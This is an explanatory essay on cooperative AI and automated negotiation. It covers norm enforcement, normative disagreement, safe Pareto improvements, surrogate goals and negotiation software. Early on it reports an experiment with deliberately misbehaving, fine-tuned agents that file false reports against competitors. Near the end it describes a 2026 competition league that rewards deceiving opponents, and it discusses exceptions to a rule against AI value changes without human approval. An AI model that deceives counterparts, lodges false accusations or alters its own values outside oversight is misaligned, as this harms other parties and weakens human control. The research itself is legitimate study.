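Once a group has a norm, someone has to report violations, and the reporter may have its own interests. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished from a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules. In the simplest system, every report removed the reported agent for the rest of the run.

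Half of the agents in each run were bad actors. The researchers prompted some to win at all costs or to abuse the reports, and created others by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. These retrained agents broke the rules more often than well-behaved ones, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations they also filed false reports against competitors. In those two simulations, the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the retrained agents' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because overfishing harms everyone else on the lake, including the agent that reports it.

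Ye and Steinhardt tried several fixes. Having a small language model check each report helped in all twelve combinations of simulation and bad actor, but false reporters could try again. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked very well against the most aggressive liars. But it also removed agents for honest mistakes, and in one case it did worse than removing agents at random.

The most consistent system kept a reliability score for each agent. Every agent starts at 2/3, and with *v* confirmed and *f* false reports its score becomes

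(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *k* sets the severity of the penalty. Each false report thus counts for more than the last. With *k* = 3, an agent with four confirmed and four false reports has a score of 0.16. If every false report counted the same as a confirmed one, its score would be 0.55, and it could keep mixing truth and lies indefinitely. The system checks a target only when the scores of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3, so this agent would need five reports to trigger a check. The method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

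There are no other agents whose reports could be compared with A's or B's accusations. If A claims that B grabbed yesterday and takes two days of punishment at $90 each, B can only deny it or retaliate. To settle the dispute, they would need a usage log that neither can alter and a prior agreement on how many hours B was allowed to use.

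## Agents that bargain from different baselines

A usage log can show how many hours B took, but not how many B was entitled to take. Suppose A's developer measures gains from the equal quotas and B's developer measures them from mutual grabbing. A then demands $75 and B demands $65, which is $20 more than the pool can produce. If neither gives way, both grab, and A gets $10 and B gets $20. Their disagreement over $20 leaves them with $90 less in total than the pool could have produced. This can happen even though each baseline has serious defenders and neither agent has lied or misjudged the facts.

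Agents that bargain from different baselines have a *normative disagreement*, as Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use the term in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They differ over the principle for choosing among deals that would benefit both. The paper considers two companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a norm. A *norm*, in the paper's sense, specifies what conduct is acceptable, how to test for violations and how to respond to them. A *welfare function*, which ranks outcomes for the group as a whole, can determine what conduct is acceptable.

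### Three defensible choices in one small game

Their simplest example is a version of a standard coordination game. Two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky, and they get a payoff only if they choose the same composer.

| | Second player: Bach | Second player: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: Bach** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **First player: Stravinsky** | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, which has the higher total. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. Nash's rule selects a coin toss between the two, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. If one player follows the utilitarian rule and the other the egalitarian rule, both get nothing.

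The disagreement comes from the asymmetry. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, every impartial welfare function would recommend a fair coin toss. Impartiality also rules out some outcomes in asymmetric games. If the players can reach either (15, 10) or (1, 11), no impartial function prefers (1, 11), although it is the second player's best outcome. But often more than one reasonable outcome remains. The pool has this problem too, since an hour is worth twice as much to A as to B.

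### Separately trained agents

Stastny and colleagues trained small reinforcement-learning agents in four repeated games. Two of the games have one obvious way to cooperate, while in the other two, reasonable welfare functions rank different outcomes highest.

| Game | Can an agent gain by defecting? | Do reasonable norms conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
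| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. The asymmetric version has one kind of coin that the players can collect only together, and another that only the player of the matching colour can collect. Always collecting the joint coins gives the highest total score but favours one player. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the other player therefore sometimes takes a coin of its own.

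The researchers used two learning methods. One was a variant of Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat, with a choice of welfare function. The other, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), makes each agent account for how its behaviour affects what the other learns, and has no explicit welfare function. They compared *self-play*, in which agents meet the partners they trained with, and *cross-play*, in which they meet agents from a separate training run.

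In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the two asymmetric games, cross-play did slightly worse than self-play when the agents had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones. In Bach or Stravinsky, two LOLA agents could fail to coordinate even though nobody had given them different norms, because some training runs settled on one composer and some on the other.

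In the asymmetric Coin Game, following a different norm can look like defection. When the disadvantaged player took one of its own coins, a tit-for-tat agent with the utilitarian norm could punish this as a violation, even though the other agent was following an impartial norm. The punishments were harsh because this variant of tit-for-tat minimises the partner's reward instead of merely acting selfishly. On a scale where 0 means failed cooperation and 1 means the best result under one of the two norms, pairs of utilitarian agents scored 0.82 in cross-play, while pairs of a utilitarian agent and one that penalised inequality scored 0.12.

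These are early results from small games. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which made the task easier than it would be in practice, since companies usually wouldn't have that information. However, the researchers tuned the training for good results in self-play, which may have widened the gap to cross-play. The experiment shows that training agents to cooperate doesn't make them compatible with other cooperative agents, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how often commercial systems would clash.

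### Flexible agents and rigid ones

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* agents, which have a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. Such an agent starts with one of these norms. If its partner seems to be following another acceptable norm, the agent draws a new one from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the norms in that set.

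In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents now failed to coordinate only if their sets of norms did not overlap. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the score was 0.69 when a utilitarian agent met one that held both norms and 0.12 when it met one that held only the inequality-averse norm.

In the pool, suppose both agents accept either deal, (75, 45) or (55, 65), and each picks one at random every day until they match. They clash on one day on average and then keep to a common norm. If only B is flexible, they also lose one day on average but always end up with A's deal. A therefore does better if it removes B's norm from its set, and B has the same reason to remove A's. The table ignores the day they lose at the start.

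| | B is flexible | B insists on 65 |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | (65, 55) | (55, 65) |
| **A insists on 75** | (75, 45) | (10, 20) |

This is a game of Chicken. Insisting gains an agent $10 if the other is flexible, but costs A $45 and B $25 if the other insists too. So A should insist only if it thinks the chance of B insisting is below 18 percent, and B should insist only if it thinks the chance of A insisting is below 29 percent. If B insists 18 percent of the time and A 29 percent, neither can gain by changing how often it insists. They then clash about 5 percent of the time, and A averages about $63.20 and B about $52.10.

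Stastny and colleagues argue that no design removes this trade-off. Suppose B's policy is an equilibrium policy for its own norm, meaning that a partner can't gain by departing from that norm. A would get $55 by accepting B's norm, so it can't get more than that by insisting on $75. In the same way, B can't get more than $45 against an A that defends the quota deal. When both insist, then, A gets at most $55 and B at most $45, which is what each would have received by accepting the other's norm. An agent that makes clashes less harmful than this gives its partner a reason to hold out. Flexibility can still be worthwhile, but developers who make their agents more accommodating also make them easier to exploit.

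### Demands that nobody can withdraw

Binding commitments can make this worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. In the pool example, each would hold out for $72, and their demands would total $144.

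The agents could instead make their demands conditional, with each lowering its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI known to back down in this situation encourages the other to make a high demand, so each has a reason to prefer an unconditional demand. Learning more about the other side doesn't solve this problem if both have already acted by the time they learn it.

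### Keeping the demands and changing the clash

A *safe Pareto improvement* is meant to make such a clash less harmful without settling who was right. The agents change how they bargain in a way that leaves each at least as well off as it would have been, whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This avoids the destruction of a war without requiring either country to give up its claim.

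Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, studied people who leave a game to representatives. By default, each person tells the representative to do as well as possible in the real game. The people may instead agree to give their representatives different payoffs to aim for and fewer actions to choose from. In the pool, A's and B's owners could do this in four steps:

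1. They expect their software to bargain from the table above, where a clash leads to mutual grabbing and (10, 20).
2. They arrange for the scheduler to enforce equal quotas after a clash, so that it really leads to (60, 30).
3. They tell the software to keep treating a clash as if it led to (10, 20).
4. The software faces the same numbers as before and therefore makes the same demands.

If the demands are compatible, nothing changes. If they clash, A gets $50 more and B gets $10 more than before. The owners don't have to agree on which norm is fair, how likely a clash is, or which agent would normally back down.

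*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) sets out the two assumptions behind such arguments. The first is that removing one of a player's actions doesn't change how the representatives play if another action is always better for that player. The second is that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scales of the payoffs. Both assumptions are weaker than a prediction of what the representatives will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding an improvement is still NP-complete under some specific assumptions, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

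The owners must also choose among safe improvements. The quotas help A five times as much as B, so B's owner might propose a different outcome for clashes. Splitting the gains over (10, 20) equally would give (55, 65), the deal B originally demanded. The dispute over the baseline then becomes a dispute over what should happen after a clash, but the stakes are lower if the owners can at least agree that some replacement is better than mutual grabbing.

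### When a milder clash raises demands

The third step is essential. Suppose the owners tell their software that a clash now leads to (60, 30).

| | B is flexible | B insists on 65 |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | (65, 55) | (55, 65) |
| **A insists on 75** | (75, 45) | (60, 30) |

A now does better by insisting on its own deal, whatever B does, because even a clash gives it $5 more than accepting B's deal. Once B knows this, it gives in and gets $45. B averaged about $52.10 before the change, so an arrangement that was supposed to be safe for both has left it about $7 worse off.

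If A's demands had stayed the same, B would have gained only about 50 cents on average, because clashes were rare and the quotas give B only $10 more than a scramble. B should therefore reject the arrangement if it thinks the chance that A will start to insist every time is above about 7 percent. "Safe" applies only to a given pair of original strategies, not to changes in them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this with moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks. An agent that expects a milder clash may choose a higher demand from the start, so the other side will agree to take part only if doing so doesn't reward higher demands. The Center is considering two versions of this condition, under working names:

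- *Participation independence*: an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part in the safe improvement.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent makes the same demand whatever it believed beforehand about whether the other side would take part.

A program that demands $75 from every version of B meets the first condition. It still violates the second if A's owner chose $75 instead of $65 because they expected B to accept quotas after a clash. The second condition is harder to check, since B would have to know what A's owner would have chosen with different expectations. The Center doesn't yet know whether the first condition is enough, and isn't sure it will keep these definitions.

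Oesterheld has pointed to a related gap in the argument. A change can beat the default strategies without beating everything else an owner could do. For example, A's owner can prefer the four-step arrangement to the old way of bargaining, but like an arrangement in which A insists every time even more.

### Games played with tokens

B's owner could reject the four-step arrangement because they can't see which numbers A's software really uses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore looked for arrangements that rely only on promises that others can check were kept.

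In a *token game*, the players write their moves on paper and reveal them simultaneously. The moves have no effect of their own, but the players have committed in advance to carry out a particular real outcome for each combination of moves. If each of these outcomes is better than the corresponding outcome in the original game, and the incentives are otherwise the same, the players can be expected to choose as before and end up better off. They can play the token game themselves, so nobody needs to inspect a representative's goals.

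Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, allow the players to pay each other as well. In one example, two players in a game of Chicken get (−9, −9) if neither swerves, (5, 1) or (1, 5) if one does, and (3, 3) if both do. The second player could also concede completely, for payoffs of (8, 0), but never would, because swerving always earns it more. That outcome has the highest total, so the players can combine it with side payments to improve every other outcome. In their token game, the payoffs are (−2, −2) if neither swerves, (5, 3) or (3, 5) if one does, and (4, 4) if both do. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, neither player has a new reason to be more or less aggressive.

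The pool has no such improvement. A's payoffs without a clash are 55, 65 and 75, and B's are 45, 55 and 65. The total is already 120 in all three cases, so neither agent's payoff can rise unless the other's falls. A change of scale that leaves A's 55, 65 and 75 unchanged must also leave A's clash payoff at 10, and likewise for B. Replacing only the clash payoffs with the quotas therefore changes more than the game's scale, which is why it changed A's incentives.

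Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by using an *outside bettor*. A and B commit that if their demands clash, A will still use all twelve hours, keep $10, pay B $20 and give the other $90 to whoever holds a certain security. They sell this security before revealing their demands. A buyer who expects a clash 5.2 percent of the time, the rate in the equilibrium above, would pay up to about $4.70. If the agents sell at that price and split the money equally, both of their payoffs rise by about $2.30 in every entry of the original table. Their incentives stay the same, and their expected total reaches the full $120.

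The bettor takes a risk, because the security is worth nothing if the demands are compatible. It profits if they clash, so it must have no way to influence the agents. The agents must not commit to their demands before the sale, since they could then raise the price by making a clash more likely. They must also not learn the price until they have committed, because it would reveal how likely the bettor thinks a clash is. These conditions seem manageable for two programs and a scheduler, but less so for two states, where a clash might mean war.

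To see how often such methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger on average. Letting players destroy some of their own payoff also helped, because one player's result could then improve in cases where the other's would otherwise have to rise too and upset the incentives. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the available improvements, since players could use payments to shift gains from one to the other. Real disputes may have more or less room for safe improvements than these random games.

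### Giving threats a harmless target

A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. B demanded $85 instead of $65 and threatened to delete A's files, which would cost B $10. A could give in 73 percent of the time, but risked losing $40 worth of files the other 27 percent of the time.

A's owner could make A care slightly more about a worthless dummy file than about the real files. B can then threaten the dummy file and expect A to give in just as often. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, the real files survive, which saves A's owner about $10.70 per threat on average. B demands the same amount as before and still receives it when A gives in. The dummy file is meant to make failed threats harmless, but it doesn't make A better at resisting threats.

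B must have a small reason to switch targets, such as a slightly lower cost of carrying out the threat, but a large reason could make the threat profitable. If deleting the dummy file cost B only $1 and A still gave in 73 percent of the time, threatening would earn B about $67 on average, more than the fair $65. A would have to give in less than 70 percent of the time to keep the threat unprofitable. The Center therefore calls the arrangement an approximate safe improvement and allows for a very small increase in B's demands.

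According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post in 2017. An agent may not need a new goal if it adopts a policy of giving in to threats against the dummy file as often as it would to equivalent threats against the real files. Either way, B has to believe that A has made the change, because a threatener that doubts A's concern for the dummy file will go back to threatening the real ones.

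The order of decisions may also matter. If the software adopts the surrogate goal before setting its own demands, it has something to lose when a threat is carried out, and so a reason not to demand too much. If it sets its demands first, it doesn't yet care about the dummy file but expects later threats to target that file, so it has little to lose from aggressive demands. The Center considers it arguable, but not settled, that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

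### Programs that renegotiate

All of these arrangements need some cooperation before the bargaining starts. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether agents would choose a safe improvement individually. In its model, each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before acting.

A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default, and works as follows:

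1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is better for both.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

For example, suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between their owners. The first owner values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second has the reverse preferences. Both value slot 3 at 1. If the assistants choose different slots, the owners don't meet and both get nothing. This may happen because each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, expecting the other to yield. If both assistants propose slot 3 as the fallback for when they choose different slots, each owner gets 1 instead. The assistants can still insist on their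 owners' favourite slots, so neither gives up the chance of getting 3.

Requiring identical proposals would bring back the original problem, because A and B may want different replacements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable replacements. Suppose A's and B's defaults clash and produce (10, 20). A accepts any improvement that gives B no more than $45, and B accepts any improvement that gives A no more than $55. The best outcome in both sets is (55, 45). If B instead accepts improvements that give A up to $75, the best outcome in both sets is (75, 45), so A loses nothing by also accepting outcomes that give it less.

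This doesn't always work with a fixed set. Adding a modest outcome could help A against a stubborn program but hurt it against a generous one, if the rule for choosing from the overlap selected the modest outcome. A program therefore has to choose its set after reading the other's code, and add the modest outcome only where it would otherwise do worse.

### What conceding would have given

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least up to a floor. This floor gives each player its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is what it would have received by conceding completely. In the scheduling example, the floor is (1, 1), the same as slot 3. If the only efficient outcomes in the pool were those in which A pays B between $45 and $65, the floor would be (55, 45).

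The proof compares an agent's original program with one that also accepts some additional replacements. These replacements are at least as good for the agent and don't raise the other agent's payoff above its floor. If the other program rejects them, nothing changes, and if it accepts them, the agent does at least as well as before. Because the other agent gains nothing above its floor, it has no obvious reason to respond by becoming more stubborn. When both agents reason this way, both reach their floors.

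This partly answers DiGiovanni's own earlier objection that an agent's fair policy protects it only if the other agent responds to it. Here neither agent has to expect the other to lower its demand. But the result needs several assumptions:

- The players submit their programs simultaneously and independently.
- The programs can read each other's code and recognise a renegotiation program.
- Everyone knows the payoffs of every outcome.
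- Each player is certain that the other won't punish a willingness to renegotiate, or respond to the additional outcomes by withdrawing others that the player would have liked.
- A player that is indifferent between renegotiating and not renegotiating chooses to renegotiate.

The players also need a common rule for choosing from the overlap between their sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that needing to agree on a rule doesn't create another bargaining problem, because a player can get the same results under any rule by changing its set.

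The assumption about punishment seems the most doubtful, because agents may demand more when clashes are milder. If a clash results in (55, 45), A gets $55 whether it insists or gives in to an insistent B, and insisting earns it $10 more if B is flexible. The same reasoning applies to B. If both therefore insist every time, they always get (55, 45), which is less than the $63.20 and $52.10 they averaged when clashes were severe but rare. An agent that foresees this may want to punish programs whose demands seem inflated by refusing to renegotiate with them, which the assumption rules out. The theorem compares programs while holding each player's beliefs about the other fixed, so it doesn't show that making renegotiation available benefits everyone.

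The floor may also be low. If A and B can divide the $120 in any way, each agent's worst efficient outcome gives it nothing, so the guarantee is (0, 0). Both agents would do better than that even with mutual grabbing. The guarantee matters more when conflict would be disastrous. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a simpler account of the result by Macé and colleagues, gives the example of two countries that can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that costs each of them 50. A country that renegotiates down to the floor gets at least zero, which is what it would get by surrendering the whole territory without a fight.

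The agents also can't count on getting more than the floor. Suppose each country has a favourite replacement and thinks the other will almost certainly accept it. Each will then hold out for its favourite, and they may end up at the floor even though both would have preferred many other divisions. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their assumptions allow such beliefs, even if the programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

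What happens when one side commits first is still an open question. Its willingness to renegotiate might reveal something about its strength, and the other side could adjust its demand in response. Software agents often take turns, so this case matters more in practice than the one where both sides commit at once.

### Leaving room for a safe improvement

The Center thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule out these improvements by mistake. In one example, a developer forbids an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult humans, and expects this to add very little risk. But the AI would have to judge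 correctly that the new goal is a surrogate goal and that it can't consult humans, and the rule exists because developers don't want to rely on the AI's judgement about its own values.

The Center plans to test when current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe improvements, or reason badly about them. Its researchers' informal impression so far is that models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material, although the models help with some tasks. The Center is unsure how well tests on current models will predict the behaviour of later ones. It also warns that training against these mistakes could backfire. For example, a model that learned to put off every commitment might put off the ones that would have made a safe improvement possible.

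## How negotiation software sets and uses a baseline

Most negotiation programs exchange offers with an agent whose code they can't read and whose preferences they don't know. Their baseline is a number that the owner enters or the program estimates. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) sets out a model that many later programs build on. Its main example is British Telecom's process for quoting the price of a customer's network, in which software agents for departments and outside suppliers negotiate prices, deadlines and penalties.

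### Preferences and the reservation value

The owner first has to tell the program what to aim for. In the model of Faratin and colleagues, the program scores each issue between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The owner also gives a range of acceptable values for each issue. The worst value in the range is the reservation value, which depends on the baseline. If the pool closes when talks fail, A can rent computing time worth $20, so A's reservation value is two hours when the agents trade only hours. B's is also two hours, which are worth $10 to B.

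A separate minimum for each issue can block good deals even if every minimum is correct. With side payments, the best deals give all twelve hours to A and money to B. If B's program requires at least two hours, the most the agents can earn together falls from $120 to $110. B needs a single minimum for the whole package, which any mix of hours and money worth $10 to B would meet.

### Offers that follow the clock

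The agents take turns making offers until one accepts or the deadline passes. Before each reply, the program works out the offer it would make next. If the partner's offer is at least as good, the program accepts it.

The simplest rule for making offers depends only on time. When an agent wants as much of something as possible, it asks at time *t* for

*x*(*t*) = min + (1 − α(*t*)) × (max − min), where α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ)(*t*/*t*<sub>max</sub>)<sup>1/β</sup>.

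Here min is the reservation value, max is the best value in the range and *t*<sub>max</sub> is the deadline. The constant κ sets the opening offer, and β sets how fast the agent concedes. With β = 1, it concedes at a steady rate. An agent with β below 1, called *Boulware*, holds out until shortly before the deadline, while one with β above 1, called a *conceder*, gives up most of its demand early.

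Suppose each agent first asks for all twelve hours (κ = 0), has a reservation value of two hours and must finish by round 10. B always uses β = 1. The table shows how many hours A would get under each offer.

| Round | Agent to move | A uses β = 1 | A uses β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 11.6 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | A | 8 | 10.4 |
| 5 | B | 5 | 5 |
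| 6 | A | 6 | 8.4 |
| 7 | B | accepts 6 | 7 |
| 8 | A | – | accepts 7 |

Nothing in the formula represents a fair division. A gets an extra hour in the second run only because it concedes more slowly. The rule also lowers every agent's demand to its reservation value by the deadline, which a patient partner can exploit. If A uses β = 1 and B uses β = 0.1, A ends up with about 3.5 hours.

A wrong reservation value changes every offer. In the next table, both agents use β = 1 and B's reservation value is correct, but A's owner may enter a false value for A.

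| A's reservation value | Hours (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | (5, 7) | (50, 35) |
| $20, the true value | (6, 6) | (60, 30) |
| $50 | (7, 5) | (70, 25) |
| $80 | (8.8, 3.2) | (88, 16) |
| $110 | no deal | (20, 10) |

If the owner enters too low a figure, A gives hours away. Too high a figure benefits A only as long as A's and B's minimums total twelve hours or less.

Even a correct change can cause trouble if it comes during the talks. Suppose A asks for six hours in round 6, and its rental option then improves from $20 to $50. The formula now makes A ask for 6.4 hours in round 8, so A takes back part of its offer. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a similar problem in freight brokerage, where a pricing model can update the program's parameters mid-negotiation. The other side can't see why an offer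 has become worse, and takes it as bad faith. An earlier method, PredictRV, smooths such jumps by predicting how the reservation value will change, but it doesn't guarantee that offers never get worse for the other side.

### Copying the other side's concessions

An agent under less time pressure can respond to its partner's concessions instead of the clock. In the relative tit-for-tat rule of Faratin and colleagues, A's next offer is

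A's last offer × (B's previous offer ÷ B's latest offer),

and the program keeps the result within A's acceptable range. The reservation value is only a limit here, so a wrong one does no harm until A reaches it.

But the rule has a hidden baseline, because a percentage change depends on where the program starts counting. Suppose A has asked for ten of the twelve hours, and B raises its offer from three hours for A to four. If the program counts A's hours, A's next demand is 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 hours. If it counts B's hours, B's demand has fallen from nine to eight, so A raises B's share from 2 to 2 × 9/8 = 2.25 hours and asks for 9.75. So A gives up either 2.5 hours or 0.25 hours in response to the same move by B. The absolute version of the rule avoids this by matching B hour for hour. It adds a small random change so that the agents don't get stuck.

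Tit-for-tat can't make the first offer in a negotiation because it needs earlier offers to copy. Faratin and colleagues therefore let a program combine rules and change their weights during the negotiation. If a time-based rule gives a request of nine hours and tit-for-tat gives eight, a program that puts three times as much weight on the time-based rule asks for 8.75 hours.

*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes *Nice Tit-for-Tat*, an agent that measures concessions against an estimate of the *Nash point*, the deal with the highest product of the two payoffs. Suppose the estimated Nash point gives A six hours, and B first offers A one hour and later 3.5. B has moved halfway to the Nash point, so A does the same and lowers its demand from twelve hours to nine.

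This program multiplies the agents' payoffs instead of their gains over a fallback, so its baseline is zero for both. By coincidence, this gives A the same six hours as the baseline (20, 10). But if failed talks lead to mutual grabbing, the Nash point gives A only 4.5 hours. B has then come 71 percent of the way to that point, and A should ask for about 6.6 hours instead of nine. A program with the wrong baseline would underestimate how much B has conceded.

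### Guessing what the other side will accept

Many programs also have an *opponent model*, an estimate of the partner's preferences or of how likely it is to accept each offer. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) shows how the best offer depends on both this model and the agent's fallback. In the paper's example, Bo has time to propose only one restaurant to Ace. If Ace refuses, Bo eats a frozen meal, which is worth 0.2 to Bo.

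| Proposal | Value to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts | Bo's average with no fallback | Bo's average with the frozen meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Without a fallback, Bo should propose fast food, which Ace will probably accept. With the frozen meal as a fallback, Bo can risk proposing sushi. If Bo has the meal but forgets about it and proposes fast food, Bo's average falls from 0.34 to 0.29. If Bo wrongly assumes there is a meal and proposes sushi, the average falls from 0.27 to 0.18.

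For longer talks, Florijn and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly adds the offer that raises the expected payoff most, then makes the chosen offers in order from best to worst for the agent. They prove that this sequence is the best possible if each offer's chance of acceptance stays the same throughout. That chance may change if the other agent uses Faratin's tactics, because an agent that concedes over time will later accept offers it refused at first.

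### The conflict deal and the Zeuthen strategy

A program can also use the baseline to decide whose turn it is to concede. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) studied this approach in *Rules of Encounter*, where they called the outcome without an agreement the *conflict deal*. In their *monotonic concession protocol*, both agents make proposals at the same time and may not later offer each other less. If neither concedes in a round, they get the conflict deal.

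The protocol doesn't determine how much each agent should concede. Lecture notes from the University of Freiburg (2004) give an example in which two players divide five Snickers bars. The first player always asks for all five, while the second starts by asking for five and lowers its demand by one each round. These strategies form an equilibrium, even though the first player gets all five bars.

The *Zeuthen strategy*, named after the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, is more balanced. Each agent's willingness to risk conflict is

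(gain from its own proposal − gain from the other's proposal) ÷ gain from its own proposal,

where the program measures gains from the conflict deal. An agent with a low value has more to lose from failure, so it concedes, by just enough to make the other agent's value the lower one. In the table, the conflict deal is (20, 10), the agents move in half-hour steps, and A begins by asking for nine hours while B offers it four.

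| A asks for | B offers A | A's willingness | B's willingness | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 | A |
| 7.5 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.58 | B |
| 7.5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A |
| 6.5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | B |
| 6.5 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.13 | A, which accepts 6 |

The agents reach the Nash division because the agent whose proposal has the smaller product of gains always has to concede. If A owed a $1,000 penalty for failed talks, its first value would be about 0.05, and it would have to make nearly all the concessions.

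Each agent needs to know the other's payoffs and conflict deal to do this calculation. If A convinces B that its rental is worth $50 instead of $20, the strategy gives A 7.5 hours.

### What the negotiation competition rewards

Researchers have compared such programs every year since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). As *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) explains, the organisers define a set of issues and give each program private preferences that stay fixed during the talks. The programs then play a round-robin tournament, and each is traditionally scored by its average payoff. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes an entrant from the 2022 negotiation league, lists social welfare, the sum of both payoffs, as a second measure. Researchers can also measure how far a deal lies from the Nash point.

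The table applies these measures to some of the earlier outcomes, with the Nash point at (60, 30).

| Hours (A, B) | A's payoff | Social welfare | Distance to the Nash point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | 50 | 85 | 11.2 |
| (6, 6) | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| (7, 5) | 70 | 95 | 11.2 |
| (8.8, 3.2) | 88 | 104 | 31.3 |
| No deal | 20 | 30 | 44.7 |

A designer who wants a high payoff for A should make it hold out or overstate its reservation value. Scoring by social welfare also favours giving A more hours, because an hour is worth more to A, so it rewards B for giving in. Scoring by distance to the Nash point penalises A as much for getting seven hours as for getting five. That distance also depends on the organisers' baseline. If failed talks led to mutual grabbing, the Nash point would be (45, 37.5), and five hours for A would be much closer to it than six.

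A program's average payoff also depends on which other programs enter. With β = 0.5, A gets 7 hours from a partner that concedes steadily, but only 5.6 from one that concedes as slowly as A does. A high rank therefore doesn't prove that a program would do well against a different set of programs.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) criticises the format because each session isolates two agents or a small fixed group. Agents can't later drop a deal for a better one, and the organisers don't systematically vary the number of rivals. This matters because an agent's outside option often comes from other possible partners. The criticism fits the classic two-party sessions better than ANAC's supply-chain league, where programs try to make a profit in a simulated market.

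*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026) describes a negotiation league in which each program dealt with several partners in sequence, and the value of one deal depended on the others. If a program fails to agree with the first partner, its payoff is whatever it can expect from the rest, so its owner can't enter a fixed number as the baseline.

In a change from earlier negotiation leagues, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (Baarslag, 2026) invited teams to build agents that try to mislead their opponents. The agents earn a reward both for the agreement and for how well they deceive the other side (ANAC, *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)*, 2026). This makes the league a useful test of how far one can trust an opponent model, but an owner wouldn't necessarily want the winning program in a long relationship. ANAC expects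 to run the same leagues again in 2027.

### Estimating the no-deal payoff by simulation

Sometimes the outcome without a deal depends on how everyone will act, so nobody can look it up, but a program can simulate it. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) did this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and move their armies and fleets simultaneously. They can make agreements, but the rules don't enforce them.

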